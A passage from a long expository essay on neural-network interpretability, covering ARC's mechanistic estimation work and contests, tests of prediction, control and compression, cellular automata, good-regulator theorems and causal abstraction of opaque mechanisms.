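This account would satisfy many interpretability projects but not ARC, which couldn't use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that are hard to analyze in the same way, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units with those of its hand-built network. The descriptions of the decoded units are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complex units. Knowing what five units do is enough to explain roughly how the network might find the second-largest number,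 but not why its accuracy is 95.3% rather than 85% or 99%.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no greater than sampling would give for the same amount of computation. An estimate of a single number could be right by luck, so ARC proposes testing a method on many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights.

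As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution, whether by people or AI. Readers have made partial progress. On the forum LessWrong, Keane described recording which ReLU units are active at each step. While that pattern stays the same, the steps are linear and can be combined into a single linear operation that is easier to study. This could help explain how the network works, but it does not yet estimate the network's accuracy. In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described estimating trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

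### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have random weights and connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The task is to estimate an MLP's average output on random inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) does this without running the network on any input. Consider a single ReLU unit whose incoming sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives its average activation as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average over 100 sampled runs would typically be off by 0.06. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, extends this calculation to a whole network:

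1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants, which are statistics such as means, variances, correlations and measures of how groups of three or more values vary together.
2. Use the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for the next layer, allowing for the effect of ReLU.
3. Repeat this for every layer, keeping as many of the higher-order cumulants as the computing budget allows.
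4. Report the mean of the final layer.

ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers, its best algorithm reaches the same error as sampling in less time, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width of the layers. The proof covers wide networks and sufficiently small errors. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases using less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't tried to optimise them for real hardware.

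The advantage was greater for rare events. An event whose probability is well below 1/N will probably not appear in N samples. Using about as many FLOPs as it takes to draw N samples, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million runs. ARC cares about rare events because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which it hopes is very rare.

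In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report estimates that are competitive with sampling for several other problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. None of these problems has learned parameters either.

The restriction to random weights is serious. Activations in a wide random network are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes that an explanation, updated at each step of training, could identify which ones the estimator should track. It compares its result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with trained networks as the inductive step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on two-layer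 networks in which only the second layer was trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks, because small errors in the cumulants build up from layer to layer. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to improve the estimates by any method, including sampling. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, cites a measurement in which a version of ARC's method that keeps third-order cumulants beat its baseline by a factor of 46 at four layers, but by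 only 1.3 at 32. For the second phase, the organisers used wider networks with 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

### Trying to define "mechanistic" by results

The missing definition matters in the contest because a leaderboard can measure error and computation, but not whether an entry is mechanistic. It matters more now that AI systems can search for better methods by themselves, since they work best with a precisely stated goal.

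ARC hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a definite margin. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, so its total over all values of N is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can always make this total finite. If so, people or AI systems could perhaps have found mechanistic estimators just by looking for a finite total.

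The conjecture held for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to its general form. ARC checked the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean and announced it on 4 December 2026. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, a weaker claim that only requires an estimator to be as good as sampling.

Another weakness of the proposed test was that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve a finite total too. These methods aren't mechanistic, because they still rely on untried inputs resembling the ones tried. An estimator's performance therefore can't show by itself that the estimator uses the network's structure, just as an observer's correct prediction can't show that the observer learned anything from an explanation.

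### An explanation with no human reader

ARC doubts that its approach should be called interpretability, since its explanations are for an algorithm to use. *Competing with sampling* expects that an explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The principle's limit on length allows this, so an explanation can meet ARC's practical standard without being as short as compression requires. Surprise accounting is much stricter about length, but it doesn't require that people can understand the explanation either.

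A student could still learn a method such as cumulant propagation, even if nobody could follow the millions of numbers it produces for a particular network. Similarly, meteorologists understand the equations in their programs, but nobody reads through the calculation behind tomorrow's forecast. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to want this kind of understanding of the method. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a contest prize for ideas rather than scores, ARC says it is less interested in opaque code that language models have optimised.

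One could object that estimating an average isn't understanding, whether or not understanding requires a human reader. Suppose a mechanistic method gives the accuracy of the 432-weight network as 95.3%. Networks with quite different algorithms could have the same accuracy, and the figure doesn't show which inputs this network gets wrong or why.

ARC can reply that the average is only what it uses to test an explanation. To satisfy the matching sampling principle, the same explanation has to work for random contexts. If the context fixes the first nine numbers in the list, the estimator has to predict how often the network will be right as the tenth varies, which is much closer to predicting particular answers. ARC also wants to estimate any quantity of interest, which could include a network's accuracy after an ablation. An explanation that supported accurate estimates of all these things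 would contain a great deal of information about how the network works. Surprise accounting rules out explanations that merely assert a surprising accuracy, because asserting it doesn't make it any less surprising.

This answers the complaint that one number is too little information, but it is less successful against the complaint about reasons. The principle only requires the error to be small on average over random contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a few unusual ones. A good estimate of how often a network succeeds also doesn't show whether the network succeeded in the usual way on a given occasion. ARC would like to detect when a network does well "for the wrong reasons", which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet stated that hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

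There is also a limit to what anyone can learn from a trained network's weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient method could derive an explanation from them alone, even one that would predict the network's behaviour well. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, before it can be hidden.

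## Whether passing one test implies passing another

An explanation of the kind ARC wants could pass a prediction test but fail a compression test. In the bracket networks, tests of prediction and control gave different results, and steering can work without a known variable. One could still hope that a good enough result on one test guarantees a pass on another.

### From a short description to a prediction

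Anyone with a short description that reproduces a network's computation can run the description to get the outputs. But the prediction test limits computation, so this passes only if the description offers a shortcut, and some very short descriptions have no known shortcut.

The standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, use to ask when a process can be predicted faster than it runs. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule, and there are 256 possible rules. This is rule 110, whose number is the bottom row read in binary:

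| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we start with a single 1, at most 2n + 1 cells matter by row n, and calculating every row up to that point takes up to about n² updates, or about a million for row 1,024. Some rules let us skip most of this work. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ, and row 1,024 has a 1 at each end and 2,047 zeros in between. Zwirn and Delahaye note that we can write down any row of rule 90 directly, in time proportional to n. They see no reasonable way to do this for rules 30 and 110, and they leave open how long a direct calculation would take.

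The evidence against a shortcut is strongest for rule 110, because it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that rule 110's steps have to be computed in sequence. That conclusion depends on a standard conjecture about the limits of parallel computing, but a general shortcut would be very surprising.

A neural network can run rule 110 too. If l, c and r are the values of the left, centre and right cells, the new centre is

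c + r − ReLU(c + r − 1) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2)

For 011 this gives 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and for 111 it gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as in the table. Applying the same few weights to every cell at every step produces a recurrent network. We can read its weights, we know its purpose, and we can describe it in one line, so it passes the compression test about as well as any network could. But nobody knows how to find its millionth row without doing most of the computation needed to run it that far.

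The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this gap. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a general-purpose computer takes to produce it from its shortest description. A string of a thousand zeros has a short description and is shallow, because printing zeros is quick. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is more or less the string itself. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to produce from it.

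An extreme case is a record of whether each program in a fixed list of 1,000 ever stops. We can compress the 1,000 answers to little more than the number of programs that stop, which takes ten bits. To recover the answers, we run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and then we know the rest never will. There is no general way to calculate in advance how long this will take.

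Logical depth isn't quite the right measure for a network that gives yes/no answers. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that a single bit is never deep, because "print 1" is both short and fast. The difficulty is in finding the right bit for every input with one program. They therefore define computational irreducibility for the whole series of results. Roughly, a series is irreducible if no program can compute the nth result for every n without computing something close to all the earlier ones.

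A prediction doesn't have to be exact, however, and this is the best reason not to be too pessimistic. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random cell by cell. But if we call a block of three cells "full" when all three are 1, then every three steps a block stays full only if it and both its neighbours were full. We can therefore predict, without running the rule, that a solid run of 100 full blocks will be gone after 150 steps, because it loses one block at each end every three steps.

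Coarse-graining helps much more with some rules than with others. Rule 30 was among the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't simplify. They found a correct but almost useless simplification of rule 110, which is that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, reports that other ways of grouping rule 110's cells reduce the work only by a constant factor at each scale.

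Most networks process an input in a fixed number of steps, so running them takes little compute and the problem is mild. It is more serious for a language model that writes thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before it.

### From control to a model of the system

It is tempting to think that nobody could control a complicated system reliably without a model of it. The best-known argument for this is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, put forward as a proof that model-making is compulsory. Their setting has three parts: the state of the system, S; the regulator's action, R; and the outcome, Z, which S and R determine together. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as constant as possible, in the sense of minimising the entropy

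H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always takes the same action for a given state of the system.

Suppose mornings are cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats the room on only some cold mornings, the room ends up at different temperatures. This controller isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the room's temperature by always choosing whichever of these outcomes is more common overall. An optimal controller may still switch at random between two identical heaters, because this doesn't affect the temperature. Conant and Ashby admit that such a controller isn't a model in their sense, but they call it unnecessarily complex. Without that complexity, the controller follows a fixed rule, such as heating on cold mornings, doing nothing on mild ones and cooling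 on hot ones, and they call this rule a model.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are fixed and, for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof also assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Under that assumption, a regulator that just copies the state as its action counts as a model, however complicated the system is. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use, but the theorem doesn't require either condition.

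Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates consistently, but these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this result to explain the many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

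Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a much stronger result. Their agent makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the environment. It has to decide well after any "local" change to the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or flipping it, and after any random mixture of such changes, and it is told what the change is. If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff.

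A simple case shows how we can learn so much from an agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent bets on whether a machine is on, and wins 1 if it is right. We want to know the probability p that the machine is on. We tell the agent that somebody will force the machine off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so it will be on with probability (1 − q)p. The best bet is "on" as long as this probability is above one half. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p must be 0.8. We can also find out how the power supply affects the machine by repeating the questions with the power supply forced on or off.

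If the agent isn't quite optimal, we learn p less precisely. An agent that averages up to 0.05 less than the best bet might switch when the machine's probability of being on is anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525. We could then conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and that we may miss weak causal links.

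Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's loss stays within the limit for every mixture of local changes to every variable.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

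Steering a network violates the first assumption, because the intervention affects the output by changing the network itself. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases. The third assumption seems the bigger obstacle. Making a model more polite with one vector shows control over one tendency, but the theorem requires good decisions under changes to every relevant variable.

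A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover actions that change the environment. It deals with agents that can carry out long sequences of sub-goals. If an agent always did as well as possible on sequences of 51 sub-goals, we could use its choices to estimate the probability of a transition, and if the true probability were 0.5, the estimate would be within 0.1 of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

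But Richens, Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on its next step, even when nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from its choices. A researcher who adds a vector, reads the response and adjusts the strength is more like this agent than the one with 51 sub-goals.

Even where the theorems apply, they don't give a researcher a readable model. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that the model could be reconstructed by querying the agent enough times. They hope this will let people extract interpretable models from capable controllers. Such a model could be very valuable for a physical system, but it may add little for a neural network, because the theorem takes the variables as given. If the variables are individual activations, the causal model is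 the network's wiring and weights, which the researcher could read from the start. To get a model in familiar concepts, the researcher would first have to find variables that correspond to them.

### From prediction to a short description

A predictor that keeps succeeding on new inputs must have captured some regularity, and a regularity makes a shorter description possible. This supports the claim that prediction implies compression, but the predictor itself may be enormous.

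A lookup table is the simplest example of something that passes the prediction test but fails the compression test. A network with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million possible combinations of inputs, and a table of its answers can predict any one of them in a single step, which satisfies even a strict limit on computation. But the table is as long as the list of answers it predicts.

Whether a large fitted predictor also compresses a network's outputs depends on how many outputs there are. Suppose a second network predicts the first one's yes/no outputs with 95% accuracy, and both answers are equally common. Recording where the predictions are wrong takes about 0.29 bits per output, compared with 1 bit to record the output directly. If the predictor has 100 million weights of 32 bits each, storing it takes 3.2 billion bits, and the total saving, at 0.71 bits per output, exceeds this after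 about 4.5 billion outputs. Beyond that point, the predictor compresses the outputs, even if it is larger than the network it predicts and just as hard to interpret.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts the shapes of proteins accurately, but Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study which found that it had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemical processes. According to Gurushankar and Grover, the philosopher Carl Craver similarly distinguishes models that merely describe or summarise a phenomenon from explanatory models, which should also give us some ability to manipulate it.

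### A definition that combines control and compression

Since control alone doesn't require a short description and a short description alone may be hard to use, one option is to demand both at once. Gurushankar and Grover's definition does this, by asking an agent for a short program that finds the smallest set of interventions for any requested behaviour. Four parameters set the difficulty:

- H is the collection of possible requests. Each request is a set of behaviours that count as equally good, so an approximate result can be acceptable.
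- L is the largest number of interventions allowed. One intervention changes what one node computes at one moment.
- M is the largest size of the program, in bits.
- Q is the number of times the program may try out a set of interventions on the system and learn whether the result meets a request.

Limiting M forces the agent to summarise the system, and the requests test whether the summary is good for anything.

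In the grid example, a message travels along the diagonal of N × N nodes, and a request specifies the node where the message should come out. The program reduces the larger coordinate by one until the two are equal. For the request (5, 2), it lists (5, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2), then reaches (2, 2), which is on the diagonal and already carries the message. Changing the three listed nodes is therefore enough. If L were 2, the program would report that there is no solution.

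The length of the rule doesn't depend on the size of the grid. Only the two coordinates get longer as the grid grows, and each takes log₂ N bits. They take 20 bits in total when N = 1,024, and doubling N adds two more. No trials are needed, so Q is 0.

Another of their examples does need a trial. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, can run on a network whose layers combine values in pairs. The request is to change a chosen group of outputs and no others by altering a single node. If the group has eight outputs, the program starts at any one of them, steps back three layers (because 2³ = 8) and tests the node there. If that node doesn't work, no single node will. Here M grows in proportion to N and Q is 1.

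The difficulty of meeting the definition depends heavily on H. A third example has only three possible requests, and each can be met by changing one link, so the program can store the three answers. A person with one steering vector for one behaviour could pass the same way. The definition tests understanding only if there are far more possible requests than the program can store answers for.

Wentworth repairs the good regulator theorem by having information arrive in two rounds. The regulator first observes the system and stores as little information as it can, and only later receives one of many possible tasks. He proves that if the tasks are varied enough and the regulator must be optimal at all of them, the stored information must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given what the regulator observed. Under these conditions, control does require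 a model, though the regulator could encode that distribution in any form, including one that nobody can read.

Requiring the smallest set of interventions makes more sense for brains, where each one may involve surgery. Gurushankar and Grover say they can find no natural reason to want the fewest edits to an artificial network. A limit on side effects would probably be a better requirement for such networks.

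### Why the undecidability theorem leaves room for success

Gurushankar and Grover use Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about computer programs, to prove that no program can do this for every system. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

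Now suppose there were an agent that could reverse-engineer every system. We could use it to do what Rice's theorem rules out:

1. Take any program and build a system that behaves in the same way.
2. Have the agent write its summary of that system.
3. Request the property we are interested in.
4. If the summary returns an empty set of interventions, the system already has the property. If it returns anything else, the system doesn't.

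This would decide the question for every program, so no such agent can exist. The argument works even if M is unlimited and L is 0. The problem therefore lies in telling how the system already behaves over infinitely many possible inputs, which the agent can't always do, and not in controlling the system.

Step 1 relies on nodes that can hold infinitely many values. On real hardware they can hold only finitely many, so the whole system has finitely many states, and Gurushankar and Grover note that their reverse-engineering problems become decidable. The proof of impossibility then no longer applies, but there can still be too many states to check one by one in practice. The ten-weight network has two activations, which at 32 bits each can take 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, about 18 billion billion. A network with 1,000 such activations has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

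The theorem is also about a single method that works on every system. There could still be a good method for nearly all the networks people train, or a special one for each. For one network and a finite list of requests, a program that prints the right answers exists. Whether it is short, and whether anyone can find it, depends on the regularities in that network, as it did with the grid.

### The implications that survive

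Under the right conditions, passing the prediction test also implies passing the control test. Someone who can predict the output after every permitted intervention can control the network by going through the interventions until one gives the desired result. Predicting only what the network does without intervention isn't enough. A causal abstraction, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, can supply the needed predictions for the interventions it covers.

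Searching for the right set of interventions can take too much computation. A fast predictor could check all of the about 167 million ways to ablate up to three of 1,000 units, but not the more than 10²³ ways to ablate ten. Control with more than a few interventions therefore requires a rule for finding the right set as well as accurate predictions.

With suitable limits, four implications hold:

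| A pass in | implies a pass in | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Prediction | the description must be quick to run as well as short |
| Prediction | Compression of the outputs | the predictor takes fewer bits than it saves |
| Prediction | Control | the predictions cover the permitted interventions, and there is enough computation to search them |
| Control | Compression | the controller must prepare for many more requests than it has room to store answers for |

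The first two conditions are easy to check by timing the program and counting its bits. The last is harder to meet, because steering experiments usually test a short list of behaviours chosen in advance. A controller that meets it has to rely on some regularity in the network, but that regularity may be usable only by a program.

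## Which tests an opaque but confirmed mechanism can pass

Interventions can confirm a mechanism that no person can read, but what someone can do with it depends on which part is unreadable. Suppose interventions strongly support each of these findings:

- A named variable: a rotated subspace holds a variable with an ordinary meaning, such as "the first two objects are equal".
- An unnamed direction: moving the activations along some direction changes the output reliably, but no human concept fits the inputs on which the direction is active.
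- An unrestricted map: the network matches a short, readable algorithm, but only after an alignment map of any complexity has re-coded its activations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues distinguish two sides of a variable. The input side is the rule v = f(x), which gives the variable's value v for an input x. The output side is the rule y = g(x, v), which gives the answer y. In the equality network described earlier, f checks whether the first two objects are equal, and g checks whether the last two match that result, being equal if the first two are equal and unequal if they are not.

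People can read both the input and output rules for a named variable, but only the output rule for an unnamed direction. When the map connecting an algorithm to the network is unrestricted, they can read both of the algorithm's rules but not the map.

### A named variable in a rotated subspace

Someone who knows both rules can predict the equality network's answer from the four objects without running it, but so can anyone who knows what task the network performs. Knowing the variable becomes useful when the network makes mistakes.

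Suppose we test the network with one unfamiliar pair at a time and find that it misjudges 30% of them. If it compares two separate judgements, two mistakes cancel out. On inputs with two unfamiliar pairs, it should then be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, provided the mistakes are independent. An observer who thought that both judgements had to be right would predict 49%. To find out which answers are wrong, we would still have to run the network and inspect the variable, as Huang and colleagues did.

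We can also use the variable to control the network's answer. Replacing its value with the opposite one should reverse the answer on every input, and in the first layer of the equality network, all the swaps had the expected effect. But a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, barely relied on its carry signal to add.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a visible sign of such false variables. They moved activations to points throughout a two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. For a subject's grammatical number, which they treat as a genuine variable, activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry signal, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed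 along the other, so the ordinary difference between the two kinds of sum had no effect on the answer. This check takes little work, but it only works if the subspace is small enough to explore.

Compression requires describing the algorithm and the subspace. Specifying one direction in a layer of 4,096 activations takes 4,096 numbers, about a two-millionth of the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The saving is smaller in a small network. The equality network that Sutter and colleagues trained has 16-unit layers, so a full rotation has 256 entries, as many as the weights between two such layers.

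In both networks, the description covers one step of one task. It omits how the earlier layers compare the objects, so it passes the compression test for the variable's role but not for the network's whole computation.

### A direction with effects but no name

A hypothetical network takes 20 yes/no inputs, computes a true/false variable v from them, and answers "yes" if v matches the last input. Interchange interventions confirm this mechanism perfectly, but v is true for about half of the roughly one million possible input combinations, in no pattern that anyone can find.

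We can easily control this network's answer by reading the last input and setting v to match it or not. We can also predict the answer once we know v, but finding v requires running the network up to the layer where it appears. If that layer is halfway through, the prediction takes about half the computation of a full run, and we skip only the half we could already describe in a sentence.

The same asymmetry affects compression. The output side can be described in one line. If v has no pattern, describing the input side takes a table of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million bits. If the earlier layers take fewer bits than that, v must have some pattern, but the weights may be the shortest description of it that anyone has.

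An unnamed direction in a language model is likely to be less extreme than this, but it could still be hard to say where its effects will stop. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model no longer worked on paraphrased prompts, and steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. A name would at least suggest which new inputs to test, so a researcher has less guidance without one.

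Researchers may eventually be able to name what a direction tracks, even if they can't now. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, researchers may not notice what a direction tracks until they vary the right feature of the inputs, and they may then need a new word for it. People can sometimes learn such concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues in which chess grandmasters improved with the help of concepts extracted from a chess program.

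### An alignment found with an unrestricted map

With an unrestricted map, the algorithm can be a single line, but a full description must also include the map. The map contains the algorithm as well as a way of decoding the network's activations, so reporting only the algorithm leaves out most of the description's bits.

One way to detect what training contributes is to find the simplest map that still fits. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the 410-million-parameter Pythia model even before training, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced. So the trained network probably contributes something that the untrained one does not, and the eight-layer map hides the difference.

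Reporting the size of the map together with the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would help, though nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced this problem before with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from activations. Researchers tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length, but they never agreed on a solution.

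The alignment adds nothing to prediction either. We can apply the algorithm to a new input without running the network, but we trust its answer because we already know that the network solves the task, which the theorem assumes. Using the map requires activations from a run, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs.

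Control is the one test such an alignment can pass, at least for the swaps it covers. The alignment could still fail if the test limits the size of the intervention, because the map may have to overwrite most of a layer.

| Finding | Prediction | Control | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named variable | Passes without a run where the network computes the variable correctly; finding individual errors takes a run | Passes on tested inputs if the network uses the variable | Passes for the variable's role |
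| Unnamed direction | Conditional on running the network as far as the direction | Passes for measured effects on tested inputs | Passes for the output side only |
| Unrestricted map | Fails, because the alignment adds nothing to knowledge of the task | Passes in principle for the swaps it covers | Fails, because the map holds the complexity |

### The argument that opacity doesn't matter

Someone could accept every entry in this table and still deny that an unreadable mechanism is a problem. The argument would go like this:

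1. Understanding a system is being able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. Anyone who has a causally validated mechanism can answer such questions.
3. So anyone who has a causally validated mechanism understands the system, whether or not they can read the mechanism.

The argument is appealing because it makes understanding testable, fits Woodward's view that explanations let us answer what-if questions, and doesn't depend on anyone's feeling of insight.

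A person who knows the mechanism can work out in their head what the network with the patternless variable would do if v were reversed. To find out what it would do if the fourth input were different, they have to change the input, run the network and read off the result, which they could do without knowing anything about the mechanism.

*Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses the same difficulty with artificial networks that neuroscientists train to predict how brain cells respond to images. Such a network can show how a cell would have responded to a different image, but the function relating images to responses remains implicit in its weights. Chirimuuta leaves open whether this counts as an explanation on Woodward's account, because he may require the dependency to be stated explicitly.

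The answers also probably don't extend to interventions nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. An experiment may show that a swap makes refusals more common on average over a set of prompts, without showing whether the swap would have produced a refusal on one prompt where the model complied.

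It is easier to find out how an intervention affects a particular case in a neural network than in medicine, because we can run the same prompt again with the intervention. But the rerun only shows the effect on that prompt. To predict the effect on prompts we haven't run, we need some reason to think the mechanism works the same way there, and a high score on the tested prompts is rather weak evidence of that.

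The claim that understanding consists of answering what-if questions faces two objections. Chirimuuta draws the first from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who imagine an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly without revealing how. They deny that the oracle would be a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions arise. Chirimuuta adds that an opaque predictor doesn't explain why the brain computes this function and not another.

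A defender of the argument could treat that as one more what-if question: what would the function have been if the brain had faced different demands? This is a good reply, but the argument works only if both premises are true for the same set of questions, and it is not clear that such a set exists. A validated mechanism is enough to answer questions about tested interventions, but it is hard to believe that understanding involves nothing more. The definition of understanding becomes much more plausible if it also covers questions about new inputs, different training and different demands, but a validated mechanism is not enough to answer all of those.

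### Why control comes more cheaply than prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the what-if argument for control but not for prediction. By their definition, a network implements any algorithm that is a causal abstraction of it. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues then implies that, if alignment maps are unrestricted, almost every network implements every algorithm for its task.

Philosophers have worried about results like this since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose definition, ordinary physical objects carry out all sorts of computations. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the definition loose, though the natural response is to tighten it, because they take causal explanation to be about manipulation, and any implementation in their sense makes manipulation possible in principle. For each what-if question that the algorithm covers, some operation on the network produces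 the matching result. The operations are also modular, so we can change one variable without changing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem can even serve as a recipe for constructing these operations, though following it may not be feasible.

The main example is a same-or-different task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to indicate whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not shown that they can. The equality network performs a version of this task.

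Geiger, Harding and Icard describe two circuits that solve it:

- The two-judgement circuit computes B₁, whether the first pair match, and B₂, whether the second pair match. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.
- The all-at-once circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair match, and D₂, which is the final answer worked out directly from all four objects. It outputs D₂.

The circuits always give the same output. We can also translate the all-at-once circuit into the two-judgement one, because B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. For instance, if the first pair match and the second don't, D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so B₂ is correctly false.

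Suppose we want the all-at-once circuit to behave as if the first pair were different. Setting D₁ to false doesn't change the output, which depends only on D₂. We also have to replace the rule for D₂ with one that outputs "yes" when the second pair differ. The circuit then gives the right answer for every input, so we have perfect control, but we got it by rewiring the circuit rather than by changing a value it was using.

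The difference between the circuits matters for prediction. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and facial expressions, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she makes two separate judgements, we would expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows, because she only has to apply to arrows the judgement she already makes about faces. If she fails, her judgement about faces was probably about matching expressions rather than sameness in general.

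If she works like the all-at-once circuit, she has no separate judgement about the second pair to reuse, and we have no reason to expect success. We could still describe her with B₁ and B₂, and the description would be correct about every intervention it covers, but it would lead us to expect success when she may fail.

Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that predicting new behaviour requires variables native to how the system works and learns. They argue that control over known behaviour is rarely all we want, because we only see a sample of what a system does, we often want to know what it will do after more training, and most tasks are too open-ended for anyone to list all their inputs. As support, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict correct answers on unfamiliar versions of a task.

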